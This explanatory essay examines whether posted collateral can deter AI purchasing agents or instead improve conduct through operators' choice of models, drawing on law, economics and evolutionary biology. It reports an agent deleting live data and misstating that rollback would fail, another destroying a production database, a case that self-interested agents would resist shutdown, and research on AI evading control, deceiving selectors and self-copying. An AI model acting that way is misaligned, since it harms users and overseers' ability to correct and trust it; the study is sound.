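# Collateral as selection pressure on deployed AI models

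## What is posted collateral, and why might losing it leave an AI agent unmoved?

Collateral is money that one party hands over in advance as a guarantee and loses if it breaks its word. Builders post performance bonds before they start on a bridge, and defendants post bail. Because the money is handed over first, the injured party does not have to collect it afterwards. Since about 2025, some engineers have proposed the same arrangement for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to buy, book and negotiate with little human supervision.

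A restaurant group might use an AI agent to order its kitchen supplies. The group is the *operator*, which runs the agent and puts up the money for it. The agent's decisions come from a *model*, a trained system that the group rents from a *developer*, the firm that trained it. Each Monday the group starts a new *instance*, one running copy of the model, to handle that week's orders. Thousands of other instances of the same model may be working for other operators at the same time.

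Suppliers are wary of promises from software, so the group posts a $5,000 bond with an independent adjudicator. A cheese supplier then offers the agent a special price, on condition that it not show the quote to competitors. The agent agrees but shows the quote to a competitor anyway, a breach called a *defection*, and gets the same cheese for $1,000 less. Three weeks later the first supplier hears about it from the competitor's salesman and complains. The adjudicator reads the agent's messages, finds the breach and pays the supplier the $5,000, and the operator's loss is called a *forfeiture*.

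Many leaked quotes would never be discovered. *Detection* here means that the supplier notices the leak, the evidence holds up, and the adjudicator takes the bond.

### How large a bond has to be

Write *g* for the gain from one defection, *F* for the amount forfeited and *q* for the probability of detection. Suppose the defecting side keeps the gain even when caught, as the restaurant group keeps its cheap cheese. A defection then brings in *g* for certain and costs *F* with probability *q*, so on average it is worth *g* − *qF*. Honesty pays when

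*q* × *F* > *g*.

With a gain of $1,000 and a 25% chance of detection, the bond has to exceed $1,000 / 0.25 = $4,000. The group's $5,000 passes, though not by much: the average defection loses $250. If the chance of detection drops below 20% the same bond no longer suffices, and at 5% it would have to exceed $20,000. (If the adjudicator could also take back the $1,000, the defector would keep it only in the undetected cases, and anything above $3,000 would do.)

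Designers of such schemes for AI agents use the same inequality, though in blockchain terms posting collateral is "staking" and forfeiting it is "slashing." *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing large populations of agents, requires that the detection probability, times the minimum stake, times the share of the stake lost for a breach, exceed the profit an agent could extract. If the restaurant group would lose only half its stake for a first breach, it needs to post more than $8,000.

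Bonds of this size are expensive, and honest operators pay for them too. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that earns fees on the money it handles and can steal part of it at any time. They focus on markets where a cheat can return cheaply under a new identity, so the loss of a reputation deters little and the stake has to deter more. Suppose such an agent can steal half of what it handles, earns a 5% fee, gives up 2% on whatever it stakes, and can re-enter for free. On their formula, leaving aside the cost of doing good work and the future business a good reputation would bring, theft pays more than a period of honest trading until the stake reaches about 46% of the money handled. That figure assumes the agent forfeits its stake after every theft. If only 25% of thefts are detected, as in the cheese example, the stake has to be almost twice the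 money handled.

### Who minds the loss?

This calculation assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat wants to keep the $5,000. A human contractor who posts a bond makes that decision, pockets the gain and bears the loss. With the purchasing agent, the instance makes the decision, but the operator gets the cheaper cheese and loses the bond. Even if the inequality holds by a wide margin, it has no bearing on what the instance does unless the loss of *F* somehow counts against whatever the instance is pursuing.

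Losing the collateral might matter to an agent indirectly. An agent that looks after its operator's money will treat a $5,000 loss to the operator as a reason not to leak the quote, if it has been told about the bond. But that agent is already loyal, and only learns from the bond what a leak would do to its operator. The harder case is an agent that pursues something else, such as the lowest invoice price, because its training rewarded low invoices.

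In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article on what the law of human agents can and cannot do for artificial ones, Kolt (2025) doubts that penalties would deter AI agents as they deter people. Contracts and courts both rely on human agents' self-interest. AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine would affect them. Kolt draws on the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and that a penalty deters a robot only if someone has written its cost into the algorithm.

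A developer could try to make an agent care about its own funds. Kolt, borrowing an argument from the philosopher Matthew Oliver, thinks this could backfire because the agent's interests would then compete with those of the person it works for. Agency law exists to manage that conflict. A purchasing agent with its own funds might start taking kickbacks, for example. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, which is one of the few sanctions that plainly works on software.

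Kolt also objects that much of the harm AI agents do comes from incompetence rather than shirking. A customer-service agent that gives out the wrong refund policy, for example, has met a situation its training did not cover. If the purchasing agent leaked the quote because it lost track of the confidentiality clause forty messages earlier, no bond, however large, would have prevented the leak. This part of the argument will probably become outdated first, since better models make fewer such mistakes, but a bond scheme has to handle those that remain, and the supplier loses money whether or not the leak was deliberate.

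In *How to Count AIs*, by contrast, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) define an agent as something that behaves in ways that promote a goal. Pursuing any goal, whether running a vending machine or discovering a drug, takes resources, above all computing power, without which the agent cannot run. They call this the resource constraint thesis. An agent that loses resources achieves less of its goal, so a competent agent will avoid conduct that puts them at risk. The argument does not require the agent to feel fear or a desire for money. They reject the objection that they are treating software as a person, because they use words like "want" in a purely behavioural sense, to predict what the system will do.

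The argument is a good one for some agents, but it applies only if the agent's goal depends on the money that would be lost. Arbel and colleagues propose to create that dependence through a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold the funds and computing power that those systems need. The restaurant group's bond creates no such dependence, because it belongs to the group, and next Monday's instance starts with the same budget and computing power whether or not the adjudicator took the $5,000.

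The agent also has to learn of the penalty while it can still act on it, and its goal has to last long enough for the penalty to interfere with it. The instance that leaked the quote finished its week's orders on Friday, and the adjudicator ruled almost a month later. Arbel and colleagues open with a story that involves a similar delay. A swarm of agents improves a household's internet connection by breaking into a neighbour's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents involved no longer exist.

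The penalty also has to fall on the agent that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to restrain Betty. If each twin is content so long as either of them gets her way, the authorities have to punish both. Similarly, a loss that falls on later instances of a model is a loss to the instance that defected if all of them share one lasting goal, but if each cares only about its own task, that loss restrains the defector no more than punishing Anna restrains Betty. Nobody can yet tell from a model which of these cases applies. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of one model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen, and concede that it is hard to say whether the two would cooperate or compete.

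An online simulation lets readers change the legal payoffs and watch language models adjust. It is offered as evidence that models respond to incentives at all. It helps show whether a model reacts to a penalty someone has described to it, but is much weaker evidence that a model would react to a penalty taken from another party's account after the instance has ended.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different agents in mind. Kolt's argument holds only if neither training, instructions nor the task itself has made the money matter to the agent, which is the natural assumption for a short-lived instance working under its operator's bond. Arbel and colleagues' argument requires a long-running agent that depends on its own funds and knows it can lose them. They do disagree about whether anyone should build such an agent. Kolt regards an AI system with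 its own financial interests as a hazard. Arbel and colleagues accept that the tendency of goal-directed systems to gather resources is usually considered dangerous, but want to use it to influence how agents behave.

### Where staking for AI agents exists

Very little of this is in use, and none of it yet covers promises like the one the purchasing agent broke. Most of the activity is on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum is a shared ledger that also runs small programs, called smart contracts, which can hold money and release it under fixed rules.

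*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft Ethereum standard, proposes public registries that record agents' identities, feedback on them and outside checks on their work. Developers can choose among client feedback, re-running the work with collateral staked on the result, and cryptographic or hardware proofs, so they can adopt the standard without posting collateral. The designers want security to rise with the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption was rapid and outpaced empirical study of the system.

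The other draft, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), does lock up money, but only the client's. The client pays into escrow, an agent submits the work, and only an evaluator can mark the job complete, which releases the payment. An agent that fails goes unpaid, but its operator forfeits nothing because it posted no collateral. The escrow therefore protects the buyer's payment but is not a bond on the agent's conduct. Contracts of this type are in use, and the software page docs.rs' *erc8183 0.5.0* lists one on the main network of Monad, another blockchain. Staking to back evaluators is further from adoption. In the developers' forum thread *ERC-8183*, a team testing an evaluator service announced "No staking required for now", and the trade publication CryptoSlate listed staking among several possible ways to back evaluators' judgments, none of them settled.

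AgentChain is the closest thing to a working bond. Its builders said in the forum thread *ERC-8004* that it was already running on Base, a network built on Ethereum. A worker locks collateral, performs a computation and returns the result, which anyone may challenge during a set window. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement over several rounds to a single step of the computation, and a proof of that step settles who was right. Eleven rounds are enough for 4 billion steps. The loser forfeits its bond to the winner. Detection works well here because a computation is either correct or incorrect, but no one can check whether an agent kept a quote confidential by re-running a program.

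The rest are designs. In *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets*, Borjigin, Zhou and He (2025) sketch a system for trading shares in property and art in which agents stake tokens and a supervising AI can have them slashed. They build on a 2025 proposal by Chaffer under which each agent would stake a token it cannot transfer. *AgentCity* includes a plan for a simulated economy of up to 1,000 agents, but Ruan and Zhang had not yet chosen the language model. In their broad survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues judged in August 2026 that crypto and AI were still at a very early stage of meaningful integration.

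*AgentCity* is unusually explicit that the human owner loses the money when an agent's collateral is slashed. Every agent traces back to such an owner, and Ruan and Zhang rely on the owner's wish to avoid that loss to keep the agent in line. This suggests that collateral could affect which models are used even if the agents don't care about losing it. The restaurant group does care about its $5,000, and after losing it, the group can run next week's orders on a different model.

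## How can a penalty improve behaviour when it deters nobody?

After losing its $5,000, the restaurant group rents a different model for the following Monday's orders. Neither the instance that leaked the quote nor the new model ever receives any information about the loss, but suppliers may still be better off if the new model leaks less often than the old one. The penalty would then have improved conduct by changing which model the group rents, without changing how any model behaves.

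### What a sanction can do

Jailing a burglar may reduce burglary in several ways. Other people may hear of the sentence and decide against burglary, which is deterrence. The burglar cannot break into houses from a cell, which criminologists call incapacitation. Prison may also reform the burglar, though it often fails to. A penalty can also work by selection, which is easier to see in a workplace. When a bank dismisses a teller for stealing and hires a more honest one, theft at that counter falls even if the old teller regrets nothing and no other teller hears about the dismissal.

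Incapacitation and selection are easy to confuse because both begin by removing an offender. Incapacitation prevents whatever that offender would have done next. Selection depends on who fills the vacancy, so a bank that replaces a teller who steals gains nothing if the new teller steals as much.

Shutting down the instance that leaked the quote incapacitates it but achieves very little, because its copies keep running elsewhere. Retraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after a failure, is the closest thing to reform. Replacement puts a different model in the group's kitchens, so what the suppliers gain depends on the successor. The bond may also deter the group's managers, who might test models more carefully before putting $5,000 behind one, but this helps the suppliers only through the managers' choice of model.

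The law already imposes sanctions on things that cannot care about them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) cites the arrest of ships as a precedent. A ship can do great damage while its owner is shielded by shell companies in an uncooperative country, so maritime law lets the injured party sue the ship itself. If the owner fails to appear, a court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. The paper suggests something similar for an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. A court could seize the agent's operating capital or "arrest" its software without first deciding whether the agent is conscious.

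Arresting a ship is useful even though the ship itself cannot be deterred. The arrest keeps it in port, the sale compensates the victim, and the prospect of both gives the owner a reason to appear in court. Seizing the capital of a self-funding agent would likewise stop it, because it could no longer pay for computing power. Kolt disagrees with Arbel, Goldstein and Salib about whether the threat of seizure would also deter such an agent.

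Leibo and colleagues add that a sanction needs a stable target with a name, which a court can find again. They mean persistent agents that keep memories and adapt over time, and they set aside the underlying models. This leaves a gap for selection among models, because a court that arrests one purchasing agent leaves the same model at work in every other agent built on it, unless somebody connects the offence with the model. The restaurant group can make that connection for its own kitchens because it knows which model it rented.

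### Firms that lose money disappear

Economists have a well-known argument about how a population can come to behave sensibly when its members don't. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, used it in a dispute over the textbook assumption that firms maximise profits. Critics said that no firm knows enough to do so, and that "the action that maximises profit" may not mean anything when every action has a range of possible outcomes. Alchian accepted the criticism but argued that economists could still make predictions, because profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever reasoning (or lack of it) led them there.

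He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, although no traveller planned anything. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, even though no traveller has changed route.

Alchian's example of a wage rise is closer to collateral. Suppose wages go up and every business owner truthfully tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour for each machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour, as the textbook predicts.

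The same arithmetic works for models. Suppose 50 of 100 restaurant groups run a model that leaks one quote a month, and the other 50 run a model that never leaks. Suppliers detect a quarter of the leaks, and a group whose leak is detected forfeits its bond and switches to the model that never leaks. After six months, about nine groups still run the leaky model, and leaks have fallen from 50 a month to about nine. The leaky model still leaks as often as before wherever it is in use. If half the available replacements leak just as badly, about 22 groups still have a leaky model after six months.

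Alchian warns that a firm can survive by luck. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and anyone who met only those pairs might credit the players in the lead with great skill. A firm's hundred years in business likewise prove little about its skill until one knows how many firms started out. Similarly, of 1,000 groups running the model that leaks every month, about 32 would get through a year without a forfeiture, and their managers could easily conclude that they had chosen well.

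The argument implies two other limits on collateral. Survival depends on being better than actual competitors, and Alchian compares it to a race that somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. If every model on the market leaks, selection keeps the ones that cost their operators least. Selection also depends on profit, so it favours honest models only if operators forfeit more for leaks than they earn from them.

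### Choosing whom to keep

An operator can drop a model without meaning to punish it. In politics, the distinction between punishing and choosing goes back to Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), which defines one person as accountable to another if the first is supposed to act on the second's behalf and the second has the power to sanction or reward the first. Voters can use this power to punish poor performance, so that incumbents work harder for fear of losing office, or to pick good types, people who would govern well with or without the threat.

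These two uses can conflict. By election day, no vote can change what happened during the incumbent's term. A voter who cares about the next four years will choose the candidate likely to do better, even if that is an incumbent who had a bad year. The threat to punish the bad year was therefore never quite credible, but the bad year is still evidence of what the incumbent is like. The restaurant group treats the forfeited $5,000 the same way, as evidence of how the model will handle next month's orders, since punishing the model would be pointless.

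*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) examines how much replacement alone can improve behaviour, using a mathematical model of elections that repeat forever. In each period, a voter either keeps the incumbent or draws a new politician at random from a pool. Some politicians are good types who always make an effort, and the rest are opportunists who enjoy office but dislike effort. Voters cannot see effort, only a noisy signal of performance, and no signal proves that a politician shirked.

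If working is only a small burden, performance is easy to monitor and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from) in which even opportunists work all the time. But the same conditions allow other equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, however long the elections go on. If conditions are bad enough that nothing could keep opportunists working in every period, then in every equilibrium each opportunist's record eventually becomes so poor that voters prefer a stranger. Every good type also has some chance of building a record strong enough to stay in office permanently. Kartik and colleagues attribute this good outcome to the inability to discipline opportunists.

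The purchasing instance is much like a politician who puts no weight on the future. It will leak the quote or keep it confidential whatever happens to the bond, so its record at least reflects how it behaves when the penalty doesn't influence it. An agent that holds back for fear of a penalty leaves a record that looks more like an honest agent's.

The theorem depends on assumptions that a market for AI models may not meet. It assumes that the pool always contains some good types and that a politician's type never changes, but a developer can update a model overnight. It also requires that replacement be cheap and that signals carry some information about effort, and leaked quotes that nobody discovers carry none. The theorem puts no limit on how long "eventually" takes, so a great many suppliers could lose money first.

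### Two workforces

Economists have measured the two effects separately in people. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to payment per windscreen, in stages over 19 months and with a guaranteed minimum. In monthly records for about 3,000 workers, output per worker rose by 44%. Individuals who worked under both schemes produced about 22% more after the change, which is the effect of the incentive on a given person. Lazear attributed the other half of the gain mainly to changes in who worked there, since the new scheme attracted faster installers and may have made the fastest ones less likely to quit.

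Piece rates are a reward, but *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2015) examines something closer to a forfeiture. Under a system called IMPACT, the public schools of Washington, DC, scored every teacher from 100 to 400. Teachers who scored below 250 were rated "minimally effective" and faced dismissal if they received the same rating the next year. Teachers just below the line are much like those just above it, but only those below it were under threat, so Dee and Wyckoff compared the two groups. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than half, and improved the performance of those who stayed by 0.27 standard deviations. Neither effect appeared after the first year's ratings, when teachers had reason to doubt that the system would last.

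Both studies show that an incentive can change a workforce's results by changing who is in it, and that this effect can be substantial compared with the effect on individual effort. But much of this selection was itself a response to incentives. The faster installers came to Safelite because they wanted the money, and the teachers who left Washington's schools chose to leave under a threat they took seriously. The studies therefore don't show that about half of a penalty's effect would survive among agents that ignore penalties. Models do not apply for jobs or resign, so with collateral the operator has to do all of the selecting.

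Models would be easier to study than people in one respect, because people change with age and experience, while an operator can run the same weights with the same instructions before and after a bond scheme starts. If nobody tells the model about the bond, it cannot change its behaviour on a given task in response. Any fall in leaks across many operators must then come from changes in which models they use, or in the tasks and instructions they give them. Nobody has yet published such a before-and-after comparison for bonded agents.

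### Do deployed models evolve?

Alchian borrowed from biology, where Lewontin (1970) later reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles that selection requires, in *The Units of Selection*. Individuals differ in form or behaviour (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will evolve.

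Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so it can be genetic or cultural. The individuals need not be alive or compete for scarce resources. He describes experiments in which an enzyme copied bare RNA molecules in a test tube. When the tube contained a chemical that hinders copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would be about 40,000 times as common after an hour at those rates. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute, so their proportions stayed the same. Similarly, a bond scheme can change the mix of models only while operators have money at stake.

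Deployed models vary, and operators keep some and drop others. Inheritance is less straightforward. Next Monday's instance has the same weights as last Monday's, a far more exact copy than any animal produces. But a developer's next model may differ greatly from its last, and the restaurant group's new model may come from another company and be unrelated to any the group has used before. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and something similar happens here when a second restaurant group hears that a rival has had no trouble with its agent and rents the same model with the same instructions.

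Copying some models and dropping others is enough to change the proportions of existing models. Building up a new trait also requires new variants to arise from the survivors, round after round. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check deployed systems for this kind of loop. Regulators would look at whether a system can start new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or add-on weights persist, how these come to vary, what decides which variants last, and what the system can reach in the outside world. The paper counts both market performance and success at evasion as selection pressures.

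The purchasing agent would meet part of this test. If the group saves the agent's notes and instructions from week to week, and managers keep the edits that lower the food bill, then the notes and instructions vary and persist according to results. But a manager, not the agent, starts each successor on Monday morning.

### Breeders and escapees

Researchers disagree about whether selection among AI systems would do more harm than good. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armies will favour selfish agents, which pursue their own ends with little regard for people. In his scenario, a scrupulous company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught if the fines do not exceed the profits. The agent with the looser limit has more options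 and will generally do better, so it spreads. Human oversight also shrinks, because checking costs money and months go by without a visible problem.

Under the looser limit, an agent may defect whenever *g* exceeds *q* × *F*, which is the same condition as the inequality for bonds. A large enough bond would therefore restrain Hendrycks's unscrupulous agent as long as somebody is likely to notice what it does.

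In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, Müller, Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry take up the warning. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it. They consider ecosystem scenarios more dangerous, but they do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers have bred cattle and maize for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, but developers will breed AI for intelligence, which makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The researchers also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for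 ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but say that this reveals little about the result. Dogs satisfy them too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by seldom letting aggressive ones reproduce. They argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction, and that today's AI is domesticated because people decide which systems to build, release and copy. They add that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI as weapons.

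Boudry and Friederich also argue that a competitive market need not produce dangerous products. Flying became safer while airlines competed hard, because passengers cared about safety and regulators insisted on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's lax security, costly legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. This is a case of selection by financial loss, but the loss came only after 270 people had died.

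An intelligent system might understand how people are selecting it and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. If deception instead evolved through Darwinian selection, they argue, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. In his later essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception currently lowers a model's chances of being selected.

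That reply is persuasive for a trait that would have to evolve from nothing. It is less persuasive for models that already differ in how visibly they misbehave, because selecting among them does not take many generations. A single round of forfeitures can remove a model that leaks clumsily and spare one whose leaks suppliers rarely trace, even if neither planned anything. Retraining has the same weakness, since companies can only train against deception they have found.

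Boudry and his critics also disagree about how near an ecosystem is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They concede that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say the abilities make an escape into uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry thinks some systems will probably escape one day, and expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Both sides would ban self-replicating AI agents.

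Collateral works like selective breeding as long as operators decide which models to run, because it gives them a reason to drop models that break agreements. It would not affect a system that copied itself onto stolen servers, because nobody would have posted a bond for it. Müller and colleagues object that so many users and companies shape AI systems that the process looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of separate breeders, and that their varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type. A common bond scheme would weaken that protection somewhat, because it would push every operator towards the same test. If adjudicators regularly miss one sort of breach, all the operators will keep models that commit it.

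Breeders have always had to judge by appearances. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that man "can act only on external and visible characters," whereas nature acts on every internal organ. Before genetics, breeders knew nothing about the molecules behind the traits they wanted, and occasionally a new potato variety turned out to be poisonous. Müller and colleagues likewise say that evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic," meaning that it tests what a system does, which leaves rare catastrophic failures hard to find.

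The restaurant group's managers can observe even less than a potato breeder, who can at least taste the crop. They cannot tell from a model's weights whether it will keep a confidentiality promise, and most weeks they don't read the agent's messages. They see the food bill every week, but they see an adjudicator's ruling only if a supplier notices a problem and complains.

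## What does an operator do with a model that has cost it money?

A restaurant group that has just lost a $5,000 bond has cheaper options than renting a different model. It can post another $5,000 or add a line about confidentiality to the agent's instructions. Most of its options keep the same model in use, and in those cases the forfeiture has no effect on which models are selected.

| Response | What the restaurant group does | Effect on the models in use |
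|---|---|---|
| Absorb the loss | Posts another bond and carries on | None |
| Insure | Pays a premium so that an insurer bears the next forfeiture | None, unless the insurer charges more for some models |
| Restrict tasks | Lets the agent reorder flour but not negotiate | The model does less work |
| Change prompts or permissions | Rewrites the instructions, or limits which quotes the agent can see | The same model runs in a new configuration |
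| Retrain | Asks the developer to adjust the weights | An altered version takes over, perhaps for every customer |
| Switch model | Rents a different one | One model loses a customer and another gains one |
| Stop using agents | Gives the ordering back to a human buyer | The model loses a customer and no other gains one |

Switching models is the only response that moves work from one model to another. Retraining is harder to classify, because the old weights are no longer used but the new ones are derived from them. Restricting tasks is a weak form of selection, since the model stays in the kitchens but handles fewer orders.

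### When a switch pays for itself

Only future losses count in this decision, so switching saves money when

(estimated forfeiture rate − successor's expected rate) × *F* × months remaining > switching cost + earnings given up.

The rates are forfeitures per month, and *F* is again the amount forfeited each time. The months remaining are how long the group expects to keep whichever model it chooses, perhaps until the next upgrade. Switching costs money because somebody has to test the new model, rewrite the instructions and reconnect the suppliers' systems. The group also gives up earnings if the old model was better at its job.

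The forfeiture rate is the hardest part to estimate. Two forfeitures in four months would be 0.5 a month, but four months is too short a record to trust by itself. A standard remedy is to treat one's earlier opinion as extra experience. Suppose that before signing up, the group had heard enough from other restaurants to count the model as having one forfeiture in 20 months, or 0.05 a month. Adding the group's own two forfeitures in four months makes three in 24 months, or 0.125 a month.

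If a successor is expected to forfeit 0.05 times a month, switching avoids 0.075 forfeitures a month, or 0.45 over six months. That saves $4,500 with a $10,000 bond and $2,250 with a $5,000 bond. Suppose switching costs $3,000 and the two models are equally good at buying food. Switching then saves the group money only if its bond is above about $6,700, so it switches with the $10,000 bond and keeps the old model with the $5,000 one.

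With only one forfeiture in the four months, the estimate would have been 2/24, or about 0.083. Switching models would then have been worth $2,000 even with the $10,000 bond, less than the switch costs. On these figures, a group that drops a model after a single $5,000 forfeiture must be able to switch for under $1,000.

The strength of the earlier opinion also matters. If the group had started with a record equivalent to half a forfeiture in 10 months, the same rate on half the evidence, two forfeitures would have raised its estimate to about 0.18, and the $5,000 bond would have been enough to make it switch.

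Unlike the deterrence condition, the replacement threshold does not include the gain from a leak, and detection matters only because it determines how many forfeitures the group suffers. If the operator keeps the gain, as the group did with its cheap cheese, some of it does count, as earnings the operator would give up by replacing the model. A bond can therefore meet one condition without meeting the other. At a 25% chance of detection, a $5,000 bond makes a $1,000 leak unprofitable but is too small to make this group replace the model. If a leak were worth $3,000 to somebody outside the group, deterrence would require a bond of more than $12,000, yet two forfeitures of $10,000 would still lead the group to replace the model.

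Insurance raises the bond needed to make an operator switch models. If a policy pays 80% of a $10,000 forfeiture, the group loses $2,000 each time, and switching is worth only $900. The insurer might then select among models instead, by charging more to cover those with bad records.

### Blaming the model for something else

Some forfeitures will be due to bad luck. If a model's true forfeiture rate is 0.05 a month, about 18 of every 1,000 groups running it would still have two or more forfeitures in four months. With $10,000 bonds, all 18 would pay $3,000 to replace the model, even if its successor's true rate were no lower.

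Other forfeitures have a cause outside the model. A manager may have told the agent to use every quote it had as leverage. The supplier may also be dishonest. The adjudicator pays it the forfeited bond, so it has a motive to invent a leak, or to pass its own quote to a competitor and blame the agent. A new model would work for the same manager and buy from the same supplier, so switching would not prevent either problem. If the managers trace one of their two forfeitures to their own instructions and leave it out, their estimate falls to 2/24, and even the $10,000 bond no longer justifies a switch.

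The cause of a failure can be difficult to trace even inside one firm. Amazon held a meeting in March 2026 after several outages of its website and app. According to *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was gone by the time of the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that user error caused it. It also blamed user error for an earlier outage that followed changes made by Kiro, its own AI coding tool. Amazon may be right, but it has a reason to prefer that explanation because it makes such tools.

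The operator's decision is harder still when several models share a job. Arbel and colleagues open with a story about a break-in involving models from four companies, in which nobody can establish which copy approved the offending connection. An operator in that position would not know which model to drop. Their proposed AI-run corporations would avoid this problem, because a badly organised one would eventually run out of money and computing power, and every model running it would stop. Nobody would have to identify the model at fault, but well-behaved models in the same corporation would be stopped too.

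### Why early bad luck lasts

Mistaken replacements would do less harm if operators later discovered and reversed them. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) explain why they often don't. Anyone who repeats what has worked and abandons what hasn't becomes biased against options that at first looked worse than they were. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

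Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that the bias arises because learners correct overly favorable opinions more readily than overly unfavorable ones. A group that thinks too well of a leaky model keeps using it, suffers more forfeitures and changes its mind. A group that thinks too badly of a sound model drops it and gets no further evidence, so its estimate stays at 0.125 indefinitely. Had it kept the model for another 20 months and suffered the one forfeiture expected at the true rate, its estimate would have fallen to 4/44, or about 0.09. Denrell extends the result to learners who merely use a suspect option less often, so a group that restricts a model's tasks is also slow to discover that it was wrong.

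Denrell and March find that the bias works against risky and new options. A bond scheme would put new models at a disadvantage because operators have little evidence about them, so the same two forfeitures raise the estimate to 0.18 instead of 0.125. Operators might keep a mediocre model with a long record over a better one that had a bad first month.

Operators could wait for a third forfeiture before acting, which would spare many sound models but also keep leaky ones in the kitchens for longer. Denrell and March describe a general trade-off in which slower or less precise learning protects good options that start badly but also prolongs the use of bad ones.

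Unlike the cat, an operator that has dropped a model can still learn how it performs elsewhere if other firms publish their forfeitures. Thousands of them may be running the same weights. This works only if the record stays attached to the model, and that link is weaker when new identities are easy to create. However, in Gatta and colleagues' numerical results, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when a cheat had to start again under a new identity than when it kept its old one and part of its reputation.

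### What operators changed after real losses

Bonds on agents' promises barely exist, so the closest evidence comes from agents that cost their operators money in other ways. In the best-documented cases, agents deleted databases.

In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and told him a rollback would not work. He recovered the data by hand. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code.

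Alexey Grigorev, who runs free courses in data engineering, fared worse in February 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website, and wanted the site to share his course platform's infrastructure to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He was also letting it run commands without asking permission. He had just changed laptops and left behind the file that lists which servers and databases exist, so Terraform, the program that manages them, had no record of them and began to create duplicates. While clearing these up, the agent unpacked the old file, which described the live platform, and then ran a command that destroys everything listed in it. This deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups.

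Amazon's cloud service found a hidden copy of the database and restored it after 24 hours, but Grigorev had to buy a support plan that added about 10% to his bill. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he calls the incident his own fault and lists what he changed. The agent no longer executes Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan and runs every destructive step himself. He also turned on deletion protection, stored backups where the same command cannot reach them, and set up a nightly test that a backup can be restored. He did not change the model. The same newsletter mentions that Claude Code had helped him update a workshop, and in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he did not want to "go back to the old way".

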